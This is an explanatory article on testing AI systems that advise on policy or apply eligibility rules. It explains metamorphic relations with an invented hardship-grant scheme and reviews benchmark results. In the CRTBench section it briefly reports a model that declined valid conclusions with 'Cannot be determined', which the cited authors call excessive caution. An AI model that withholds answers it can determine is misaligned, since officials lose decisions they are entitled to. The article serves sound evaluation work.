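# Testing AI systems for logically consistent policy outputs before deployment

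## What it means for policy outputs to be consistent

Public bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise on policy and to apply written rules to individual cases. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text and produce text in reply to a request. A *policy output* is such a system's answer to what a public body should do. Consistency testing checks whether these outputs follow consistently from the system's inputs, which officials need to know before they rely on them.

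A system's outputs are *consistent* when they agree with each other in the ways that logic or the rule in force requires, given how the inputs are related. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found no single agreed definition. Some of the work it covers concerns factual consistency, which is whether a text contradicts its source document, rather than whether a system's answers agree with each other.

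In an invented example, a council pays a hardship grant to anyone whose monthly income is under 1,500 and whose savings are under 6,000. People made homeless in the last 30 days are exempt from the savings limit but not the income limit. The council is also deciding whether to extend the grant to students, pilot an extension, or leave the scheme as it is.

### Recommendations and rule-based decisions

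When the system decides whether one applicant gets the grant, its output is a *rule-based decision*, the result of applying a written rule to the facts of one case. The rule determines the answer, so an official can work it out from the file. The student question calls for a *policy recommendation*, which is advice on an open question where several answers may be defensible. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, treat such questions the same way in *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). They had a model draft a strategy against violent crime, looked for provisions that met a range of objectives rather than for one right answer, and judged the drafts fit only to start a discussion among people.

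Many real tasks combine fixed rules with judgement. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how homelessness services in St. Louis use a questionnaire to produce a vulnerability score, which caseworkers then combine with their own discretion to set priorities. A tester has to assess these two steps separately. The score is calculated by rule, so a system that gets it wrong has made a mistake. The caseworker's judgement is closer to a recommendation, and a system that departs from it may have weighed the same factors differently.

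### Why a system's answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policymakers that the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick usually involves chance (engineers call this sampling), so the same input can produce different outputs.

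A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so its answers should be repeatable, but often they aren't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to the way servers batch requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the system picks, and all the text that follows may then diverge.

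In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one fixed model at temperature zero picked the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts. It made each comparison ten times with identical inputs. The verdict never changed for 40 of the prompts, but for the other ten, roughly one in three pairs of runs disagreed. The trial was small, but testers can use its finding that the variation was concentrated in close calls.

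Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the causes of inconsistent outputs other than token sampling. One is context, which is everything the system sends to the model along with the user's question, including standing instructions, stored memory and documents it has looked up. Two officials who type the same question may therefore send different inputs without knowing it. Wording is another cause. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with political statements. In some of them, paraphrasing a statement was enough to switch a model between agreeing and disagreeing. Larger models were more consistent, though not completely.

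Providers also change the model itself, sometimes without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply eligibility rules, reports that several of its results could not be reproduced six weeks later with the same prompt and test program. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without announcing it, but a single failure could just as easily be chance. Either way, a test result applies to one version of a model on one date,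 with its instructions and settings, and a tester has to record all of these.

### Four properties

"Consistent" can refer to four properties, and a system may have some of them without the others. Testing for them starts from one input, the *base case*. A *variant* is the base case with one controlled change, and a base case and all its variants form a *question family*.

The simplest kind of consistency is giving **the same answer to the same input**. If the council submits an applicant's file on Monday and resubmits it unchanged on Tuesday, the decision should be the same. *Rerun disagreement* is how often a system gives different answers to exactly the same input. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three 2024 models 500 questions, 20 times each at temperature zero. Each question asked which of two parties should win an American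 appeal case on which the judges had split. Claude 3.5 picked each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The models are old and the cases deliberately hard, so these figures don't indicate how a current system would handle a routine grant, but they show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Pokharel and colleagues had two small models each rank the same homeless households twice. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48.

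A system should also give **the same answer to equivalent inputs**. An applicant with an income of 1,400 and savings of 5,000 should get the same decision whichever figure the form lists first, and reordering the paragraphs of a council's grant rules should not change who qualifies. Rerunning the same input does not test for this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from a fixed table of results, and two closely similar prompts sometimes produced lists with little in common, even when each prompt's list was very stable across reruns. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the gap may be legitimate, and a tester has to be sure that two inputs are equivalent before calling a difference a failure. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a clearer failure. A model judged an AI agent's conduct against a written policy and gave the same verdict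 through three reruns, but it reversed the verdict when the policy's exception clause moved to the front of the text, although the exception had no bearing on the case.

A system that approved everybody would be perfectly stable, so consistency also requires **a different answer when a relevant fact changes**. If the applicant's savings rise from 5,000 to 7,000, the answer should change from yes to no. If she then reports that she lost her home ten days ago, it should change back to yes. The answer must also change in the right direction. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made GPT-3.5-turbo more likely to decide in favor of bail.

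A rule determines which facts are relevant to a rule-based decision, but for a recommendation somebody has to judge which facts and arguments are relevant. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models can change their decisions on hard legal questions in response to arguments. A model advising on the student grant should be open to good arguments, but an applicant's eloquence should not affect its answer to whether 7,000 is under 6,000. According to the paper, anyone using a model for administrative decisions should take account of that model's persuadability and stability.

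Finally, **answers to connected questions should not contradict each other**. Suppose an official asks whether the council should extend the grant to students this year, and the system answers yes. In a separate session, a colleague asks whether the council should leave the scheme as it is, and the system again answers yes. Neither answer looks odd alone, but they contradict each other. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) examines a simple case, pairs of descriptions of which exactly one must be true, such as a switch being on or off. The probabilities a model gives to the two descriptions should sum to one. When the models had no evidence about the facts, every model in the study broke this requirement on all six types of pair.

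### Consistency and correctness

A system can pass tests for all four properties and still be wrong. Suppose the council's system applies a savings limit of 5,000 instead of 6,000. It gives each file the same answer on every run and in every wording, its answers never contradict one another, and it moves from yes to no when savings rise from 4,000 to 7,000. But it refuses people with savings of 5,500 who are entitled to the grant, and only a test case with savings between 5,000 and 6,000 would expose the fault.

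Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how common such errors are. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial exam questions and a set of financial calculations, all with known answers, and on variants of each. They scored the agreement among a model's answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as consistent. The 23,170 observations divided as follows.

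| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| Inconsistent | 6.8% | 3.5% |

Consistency was some evidence of accuracy. About a third of the inconsistent observations were wrong, compared with about 6% of the consistent ones. But the models were consistent most of the time, so 60% of all the wrong answers were among the consistent observations. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so more reruns would not have helped. A second model would not have been a reliable check either, because the two models shared 159 of these errors, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently. The proportions may well differ outside finance. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone moving to a new field to check a small sample with known answers before treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. It seems that public bodies should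 do at least this.

Inconsistency is stronger evidence than consistency, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. If a system approves and refuses the same applicant on the same facts, one of those decisions is wrong. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup. The model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we cannot tell which from the contradiction alone. A good score on single questions does not rule out such failures. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) found models that answered nearly every base question correctly but made errors on logically equivalent versions.

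When a question is open, opposite answers can both be soundly reasoned. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. Likewise, "extend" on Monday and "leave as is" on Tuesday may both be defensible, but the council cannot follow both. The problem is that officials received the answer as considered advice, though another run would have reversed it.

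### Testing without knowing the right answer

Testers usually check a program by comparing its output with the correct one, but for policy outputs they often have no correct output to use. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is any means of determining whether an output is right. The student question has no agreed answer. Each grant decision does have a correct answer, but a person must work it out from the file, and Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that answers prepared by people are scarce and expensive. Sometimes the facts never become known. For example, Fluri and colleagues note that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect would reoffend if the suspect is in jail.

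Testers can get around this problem by checking consistency, because they can know how two answers should relate without knowing whether either is correct. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, and the model found no clear relation between them. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, it answered that the sentence did follow. At least one answer had to be wrong, and a computer could detect that without an answer key. A *metamorphic relation* is a statement of how outputs must relate when inputs relate in a given way. For the council, one such relation is that listing an applicant's savings before her income must not change the decision.

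The method works only if the tester is right that the relation should hold. Fluri and colleagues mostly test relations that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real fault, and accept that they will find fewer faults. A single violation shows that a system is inconsistent, but passing a thousand tests doesn't show that it will be consistent on the next case.

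## Writing down what must stay the same and what must change

### From route finding to language models

Metamorphic testing began in ordinary software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) noticed that testers usually put a test aside once the program passes it, although the program may still contain faults that the test's input did not expose. They proposed building new tests from tests the program had passed, and chose the name because each new test evolves from an old one.

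One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network. If the network is large, it is hard to check that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. And if the shortest route passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the shortest distance from A to B. A tester can run the program on all these pairs and compare the results without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues wrote a version with one faulty line and showed that such comparisons can expose the fault.

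Researchers began applying the method to language much later. Cho and colleagues searched for relations that testers had used on text-processing systems and found no suitable study from before 2018. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-wrote, surveys 93 studies and dates the field's rapid growth to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

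### The definition

Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)), \quad n \ge 2$$

Here *f* is the system, each *x* is an input, and *f(x)* is the system's output for *x*. *R_i* is the input relation, *R_o* is the output relation, and the arrow means "implies", so if the input relation holds, the output relation must hold too. For example, when the order of facts must not affect the decision, the input relation is "the two files contain the same facts in a different order" and the output relation is "the two decisions are the same".

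A system violates the relation only when the input relation is true and the output relation is false. If the input relation is false, we learn nothing from the test. Suppose a tester's program reorders an applicant's file and accidentally drops the savings figure. The system may now give a different decision, and it may be right to do so.

Zheng and colleagues add that the relation must be a necessary property, one that every correct system has. "Applicants with children usually do better" may be true of a council's past decisions, but a correct system could break it, so it can't serve as a relation.

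To run a test, the tester picks a base case, changes it to make a variant, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. With a language model, the tester also has to keep the rest of the input the same. Cho and colleagues treat each input as a text plus the instructions for handling it, and they change only the text. A council would likewise hold its grant rules and standing instructions fixed while it varies the applicant's file. To learn whether the order of the rules matters, it should run a separate test in which it reorders the rules and holds the file fixed.

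### Tax software

Before language models became common, researchers had already used the method on legal rules. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, wanted to test programs that fill in American tax returns. Working out the correct return for one taxpayer requires accounting and legal expertise. But the law often settles how two similar taxpayers must compare, and the paper connects this to the doctrine of precedent, under which similar cases get similar rulings. With legal and tax experts, the researchers drew 16 relations from the publications of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. A simple relation of this type is:

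$$\forall x,y:\ (x \equiv_{age} y) \land (x.age \ge y.age) \Rightarrow F(x) \ge F(y)$$

*F* is the refund the program calculates. Under the formula, if two taxpayers are identical except in age, the older one's refund must be at least as large as the younger one's. The symbol ≡ with "age" beneath it means "identical except in age". Without that condition the relation would be false, since an older taxpayer may well have a higher income and a smaller refund.

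Testing some rules requires comparing more than two inputs. The education credit shrinks for couples with incomes between 160,000 and 180,000 dollars, so one of the relations compares four couples. It requires a larger claim to raise the refund at least as much for a couple with an income below 160,000 dollars as for a couple in that range. A council whose grant shrinks as income rises would need similar relations.

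The researchers generated tens of thousands of fictitious taxpayers for each relation and ran them through OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. In 2020, couples with incomes above 56,844 dollars were not eligible for the earned income credit, a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers, so claiming it should not have changed their refund. In the 2020 version, it changed the refund in all 18,258 tests. Apparently the program's developers had not updated it for that year's limit.

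The relations also need updating when the law changes. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not take the earned income credit, and the program broke this rule in 16,381 of 19,936 tests. In 2021 the law let them take it. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues changed the relation to match, and the 2021 program passed all its tests, though no one had repaired the fault. With the old relation, testers would have reported thousands of false failures.

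### Deriving relations from a policy text

Restating the hardship grant's rule as a single condition makes it easier to derive relations. An applicant qualifies if her monthly income is under 1,500 and either her savings are under 6,000 or she became homeless in the last 30 days. For each fact, the tester can then work out what must happen when only that fact changes. Anything the rule does not mention, such as wording, layout or the applicant's pets, must make no difference.

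In the table below, the applicant has an income of 1,400, savings of 5,000 and no recent homelessness, except where a pair lists a different value. The arrow separates the base case from the variant.

| Relation | Test pair | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "I have savings of 5,000" → "My savings come to 5,000" | Same decision |
| Order of facts | Income before savings → savings before income | Same decision |
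| Irrelevant detail | The file → the file plus a sentence about her cat | Same decision |
| Direction | Income 1,400 → income 1,200 | If the base case qualifies, so does the variant |
| Income threshold | Income 1,499 → income 1,500 | Yes, then no |
| Savings threshold | Savings 5,999 → savings 6,000 | Yes, then no |
| Exception applies | Savings 7,000 → savings 7,000, became homeless ten days ago | No, then yes |
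| Exception leaves the income limit | Income 1,600 → income 1,600, became homeless ten days ago | No both times |
| Exception expires | Savings 7,000, became homeless 10 days ago → 40 days ago | Yes, then no |
| Negated fact | Savings 7,000, "became homeless in the last 30 days" → "did not become homeless in the last 30 days" | Yes, then no |
| Negated question | "Does she qualify?" → "Does she fail to qualify?" | Opposite answers |

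The direction relation is weaker than the threshold relations, but a tester can apply it to any file, including one that nobody has decided yet. If the system approves an applicant, it must still approve her when her income is lower. If it refuses her, either decision is acceptable at the lower income, because she may have too much in savings.

Threshold pairs should use values as close to the limit as the units allow. A test at 5,999 would catch the mistaken savings limit of 5,000 described earlier. The limit itself matters too, because "under 6,000" excludes an applicant with savings of 6,000, while "up to 6,000" includes her.

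For an exception, the tester needs relations covering both the requirements the exception removes and those it leaves in place. A system that approves everyone who was recently homeless would pass the test that the exception applies but fail the test that the income limit still holds. Performance on such rules can vary a lot between models. In *Confidently Wrong*, the leading models got every case right on the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which applicants can meet by several routes, while the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. A council that switches to a cheaper model should therefore run these tests again.

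A test set needs plenty of relations that require the decision to change. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes how Escher and Banovic checked an online screening tool for public benefits in Pennsylvania by comparing it with their own program implementing the official handbook. For subsidised child care, the tool declared every test household ineligible, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. A system that refuses everybody would satisfy the direction row and every "same decision" row in the table, but it would fail the threshold and exception rows.

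Writing relations by hand is slow, and language models can help draft them. Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, had GPT-3.5 translate 33 tax relations from English into logic. Even with worked examples, it made one or two mistakes per relation on average. It often left out the "identical except" condition, and it sometimes copied a "greater than or equal" sign from an example when the inequality should have pointed the other way. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses groups of model agents to infer relations from legal documents and structured examples. But a reversed sign produces a test that correct systems fail, so someone who knows the rule should still read every relation before use.

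The Australian government's technical standard for AI (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) covers systems that agencies buy as well as those they build. Its *Statement 26* requires agencies to define how they will tell a passed test from a failed one. Under that heading it lists "considering metamorphic testing" for systems where nobody can specify an exact output. Agencies that adopt the standard therefore have to consider the method but don't have to use it. The statement also requires a degree of independence between testers and developers, and recommends tracing tests back to requirements. Tracing a metamorphic relation could mean recording the clause it comes from and the date of the text.

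### What large-scale testing found

Cho and colleagues ran the most extensive trial on language models. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, and collected 191 different relations. Most require the outputs to stay the same, and the next largest group requires them to differ. They then built a tool, LLMORPH, that applies 36 of the relations automatically, and used it on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things.

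GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 violated the relation being tested in 18% of 561,267 tests. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate at 14% and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. All three models are now old and none of the tasks involved policy, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current system would handle grant applications. The differences between relations are more instructive. Failure rates ranged from 0% for some to 80% for another, so an average depends heavily on which relations the tester chose.

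The researchers also had the correct answer to each base case, so they could see which errors the method misses. The model's base answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation still held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the variant. In another 11% of all tests, the base answer was right but the relation failed. An ordinary test of the base case would have counted these as successes and missed the likely fault in the variant. A public body with a few hundred decided files should therefore check the model's answers against those files as well as testing the relations.

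Many of the reported violations were false alarms. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand (the paper gives its size as 937 in one place and 967 in another) and judged about 60% to be genuine. They took equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 60% does not apply directly to all the violations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), their later description of the tool, puts the share of false alarms at 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester therefore has to correct a raw failure rate for false alarms before relying on it.

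### Where false alarms come from

The most common cause was a bad variant, where the program that rewrote the text had changed it too much or too little. In one example, the program was supposed to add a harmless spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model that cannot answer the new question has not contradicted itself.

Rewording with negation is particularly risky. *PCS* (2025), a study of how to score a model's confidence, illustrates its method with a news story in which regulators accuse Amazon of acting to "overcharge sellers". In the version rewritten with double negatives, they accuse the company of something that "doesn't undercharge sellers". But a company that charges the correct price doesn't undercharge anyone either, so the accusation has changed. The same can easily happen with grant rules. "Savings under 6,000" and "savings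 not over 6,000" look equivalent but give different answers for an applicant with exactly 6,000.

Two texts can also be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, while replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the review's positivity score. Zheng and colleagues use a similar change, from "good" to "excellent", as an example of a valid relation, but their system only labels reviews positive, neutral or negative. For the hardship grant, "I earn 1,400 a month" would be a safe rewording of "my income is 1,400" if only wages counted as income. If pensions count too, the reworded file doesn't show whether the applicant has other income.

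Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. LLMORPH measured how similar two free-text answers were, and it sometimes counted "unknown" and a longer way of saying the same thing as different answers. Sometimes the two answers differed but were both right, such as that Charles II was the son of Charles I and that he was his successor. These problems did not arise when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because the model had to choose from three fixed labels. A council can avoid most of these false alarms for grant decisions by having the system state "approve" or "refuse" separately from its reasons.

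Rerunning the failed tests does not separate false alarms from genuine faults. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. Among the violations they had reviewed by hand, 21% of the genuine ones failed all ten times, compared with 46% of those caused by a bad variant. A variant with the wrong facts is still wrong on every run, which would explain the difference. A failure that recurs every time may be a serious fault in the system or a mistake by the tester, and someone has to read the pair to find out which.

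### Screening the variants

The easiest protection is to make changes that a computer can check. If the applicant's file has separate fields for income and savings, a program can alter one figure and confirm that the others haven't changed. It should also update every place where the figure appears. A file that lists an income of 1,400 but still includes a payslip for 1,600 is contradictory, and the system may be right to treat it differently. LLMORPH lets testers attach such conditions to a relation and discards any pair that doesn't meet them.

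Paraphrases need closer checking. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how models decide complaints written in different styles, used two models that were not being tested to compare a sample of rewritten complaints with the originals. These auditing models listed every factual difference, including changes in dates, responsibility, certainty and the remedy requested, and rated whether each could reasonably change the outcome. A separate program checked that years and dollar amounts matched exactly. To test the auditors, the researchers included 100 control edits and treated an auditor as valid only if it flagged at least 80% of them.

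The auditors did not know what the tested systems had decided. Public bodies should also withhold the results from reviewers, because a reviewer who knows that a pair failed may look harder for a flaw in it than in a pair that passed. It is also better to write the variants with a model other than the one under test. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write variants and also tested it, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their results.

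Screening by people is slow, but they don't have to read everything. For a grant system, it seems reasonable for them to read every paraphrase template once before testing, a random sample of the finished variants, and every pair that fails.

### Relations that look binding but are not

A tester can produce perfect variants and still report false failures if the policy does not require the relation being tested. Under the council's scheme, a lower income never disqualifies an applicant from the grant. The same relation would be wrong for the American earned income credit, which is for workers, so a person whose earnings fall to nothing can lose it. The tester has to derive the direction of each relation from the text of the scheme, not from a general idea of how benefits work.

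Vague wording causes more trouble than numbers do. The council's rule refers to people who became homeless, and an applicant who has been sleeping on a friend's sofa for ten days may or may not count. *Speaking of Language* (2026) explains that many American judges begin with a text's ordinary meaning, as the public would understand it. It also reviews early experiments on whether language models can judge ordinary meaning, in which the leading models agreed with people to some extent but could still give implausible answers when they had to say yes or no. If the council has never decided whether sleeping on a sofa counts, the tester cannot validly require "no, then yes" for that pair, but can still require the system to treat the sofa case the same way however the applicant words it.

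The purpose of a rule can matter as well as its text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that models' judgements about whether somebody had broken a rule depended on both, much as people's judgements do. Irrelevant changes to the instructions shifted the answers somewhat but did not remove this pattern. If a variant leaves the literal conditions unchanged but alters a fact that bears on why the rule exists, a tester who reads only the text will expect the same decision, while a lawyer might defend a different one. The text should be enough to determine the required result for a numerical limit, but for a term like "homeless" the tester ought to ask the officials who apply the rule before fixing that result.

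Discretion weakens a relation but doesn't always remove it. If the council adds a clause saying an officer *may* waive the savings limit in cases of exceptional hardship, raising an applicant's savings from 5,999 to 6,000 no longer has to change the decision, because a waiver would be lawful. But an applicant with 6,000 in savings and without exceptional hardship must still be refused, and adding a serious illness to a file should not make a waiver less likely. The order in which an applicant lists her circumstances should still make no difference. The tester can keep these relations and drop the threshold test for anyone who might qualify for a waiver.

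Sometimes the rules conflict. The council's scheme might count income for the month of application while its staff guidance uses the average of the last three months. An applicant who earned 2,000 in each of the two earlier months and 1,000 this month qualifies under the scheme but not under the guidance. Caseworkers may well have been deciding such cases differently for years. A tester who picks one rule will record every answer based on the other as an error. The council has to decide which text prevails, and until it does, the tester should leave these files out of the failure count and report the conflict separately.

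## Testing choices between fixed answers

The easiest outputs to test are choices from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a grant application, or "extend", "pilot" or "leave as is" for the student question. A computer can compare these answers exactly, so nobody has to judge whether two paragraphs give the same advice.

### Running the test

The tester first writes base cases. For rule-based decisions, an official should work out the correct answer to each one from the rule, and about half the answers should be yes and half no. If 80% of a council's test cases deserve approval, a model that approves everyone scores 80%. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models simple inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most of the models leaned towards yes or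 towards no, whatever the question. To expose such models, they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and questions whose right answer is no, and reported the lower figure. A model that always answers yes scores zero on this measure, and only nine of the 29 beat chance. Most of the 29 were models that anyone can download, so the leading commercial systems may do better.

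A base case for a recommendation has no correct answer, but a reasonable official should be able to defend every option on its list. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) had each scenario reviewed by at least two people who had not written it. The reviewers removed wording that favoured one option and checked that each option was realistic.

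Next, the tester writes the variants. Each family needs some variants that should keep the answer the same and at least one that should change it. For the student question, the tester can reorder the options, or ask whether the council should leave the scheme alone instead of whether it should extend it.

Someone then has to check the questions by hand, preferably in two rounds. Gu and Chen read every base question in their test set before making any variants, since a mistake in a base question would carry over to all its variants. They then checked that each variant kept or reversed the answer as intended. They also set the expected answer to each reversed question individually, because swapping yes and no automatically doesn't always work. For example, if an applicant's income is low enough and she has not recently been homeless, but her file leaves out her savings, we can't determine whether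 she qualifies. The right answer is therefore the same whether the model is asked if she qualifies or if she fails to qualify.

The system should receive each question in a separate session. If it can see its earlier answer, it may repeat it, and the test will miss a contradiction that two officials working separately would run into. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) audited 23 models, sending every question as an independent request with no memory of the others and no access to tools or documents. A council whose system looks up documents should leave that feature on, since officials will use it, and clear only the memory. The council should also ask each question several times, so that it can tell the effect of a new wording from the normal variation between answers to the same wording.

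The score is family consistency, the share of families in which every member gets the answer it should. For a recommendation, an answer is wrong if it conflicts with the answers to the other members. Families should be about the same size, because one wrong answer fails the whole family and a larger family has more chances to fail. If sizes differ, the tester can at least stop the largest families from dominating an average. Most of the scenarios used by Jensen and colleagues appeared fewer than 100 times with different countries filled in, but a few appeared more than 1,500 times. The researchers calculated a rate for each scenario and then averaged the rates. Any such score also needs a confidence interval, which the tester should consider when choosing a pass mark.

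### Logically equivalent questions

Gu and Chen presented their test set, CRTBench, in July 2026. It has 350 families of five questions, with 50 families for each of seven kinds of reasoning. A family consists of a base question and four versions of it, each changed by one logical or grammatical operation. The table illustrates these operations with the hardship grant, but the scores come from CRTBench's own questions. They give the share of families in which GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered both the base question and the changed version correctly.

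| Operation | Example | Required answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | "If she gets the grant, her income is under 1,500" → "If her income is not under 1,500, she does not get the grant" | Same | 72.4% |
| Double negation | "Does she qualify?" → "Is it not the case that she does not qualify?" | Same | 84.6% |
| Rewriting "all" and "some" | "Every applicant qualifies" → "No applicant fails to qualify" | Same | 90.0% |
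| Negated question | "Is she eligible?" → "Is she ineligible?" | Opposite | 94.6% |
| Passive voice | "The council approved the claim" → "The claim was approved by the council" | Same | 98.7% |
| De Morgan's laws | "She does not meet both limits" → "She fails the income limit or the savings limit" | Same | 100% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its family consistency was only 60.3%. A model has five chances to fail each family, but this explains little of the gap. If the model had been 98.9% accurate on every version, with errors falling at random, it would have passed about 95% of the families. The rewording made the questions harder, mostly through the contrapositive and the double negative. Changing from active to passive voice made almost no difference.

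Scores on the base questions alone would have given a tester no reason to prefer one OpenAI model to another. GPT-5.4, the larger model, also scored 98.9% on them, and o4-mini, an earlier model built for reasoning, scored 98.6%. Family consistency was 86.6% for GPT-5.4 and 96.9% for o4-mini.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Raising it from none to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Most of the improvement came on the tests where the model had been weakest. For instance, its score on contrapositives rose from 72.4% to 94.5%.

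The same change left GPT-5.4 at 86.6% because it produced equal gains and losses. With high effort, the model passed 36 more families across three kinds of reasoning, including 22 on nested negation, where a question stacks several negatives. It passed 36 fewer on quantifiers (words like "all", "some" and "none"), where its consistency fell from 92% to 20%.

Almost all of that fall came from GPT-5.4 answering "Cannot be determined" more often. Without reasoning, it gave that answer to five of the 250 quantifier questions. With high reasoning effort, it did so 119 times, and the answer was wrong every time according to the answer key. Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution, since the model was declining to draw valid conclusions rather than drawing the opposite ones. GPT-5.4-mini also got worse at rewritten quantifiers when it reasoned more, falling from 90% to 70%, but its total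 still rose because it improved so much elsewhere.

A council should therefore report results for each kind of variant as well as the total, and repeat the test if it changes the reasoning setting. It shouldn't expect an instruction in the prompt to have the same effect as changing that setting. When Gu and Chen told the models to think step by step, GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose by only 1.4 points and GPT-5.4's did not change.

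A sudden rise in "cannot be determined" answers is also a reason to recheck the answer key. For example, "every applicant from the hostel qualifies" doesn't imply that some applicant from the hostel qualifies unless somebody from the hostel has applied. If the file doesn't establish that, "cannot be determined" is the right answer. How much an unnecessary "cannot be determined" should count against a system is decided when setting the pass mark.

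CRTBench's percentages are useful for deciding which variants to write first. They don't predict how often a system will mishandle a grant file, because the benchmark consists of short logic questions built from templates.

### Negation

Policies contain many prohibitions and exclusions, so a public body needs to know whether a system handles "not" reliably. This is hard to test because negative questions in English are often ambiguous. For example, "Is she not eligible?" can sound like a request to confirm that she is. Hasan and colleagues compared two ways of writing the same negation, "not correct" and "incorrect", and found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points. A tester can avoid much of this problem by asking the system to choose between "eligible" and "ineligible" instead of yes and no.

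*When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested how 16 models handle negation in 14 ethical dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and law. In one, a repairman who can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt includes the proposal "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and the model has to agree or disagree.

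Agreement means opposite things in the two versions, so the researchers converted every answer to the same scale:

| Proposal | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "He should rob the store" | Supports robbery | Opposes robbery |
| "He should not rob the store" | Opposes robbery | Supports robbery |

A model with a settled view should support the action equally often under both wordings. Across all the dilemmas, four small models that anyone can download supported the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The figures were 25% and 34% for American commercial models, and 37% and 21% for Chinese ones.

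The figures for the small models suggest that telling them not to do something makes them favour it, but the raw answers point to a simpler explanation. These models agreed with "should" about 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time. They mostly disagreed with whatever was in front of them. Elkins and Chun offer a check that makes this visible:

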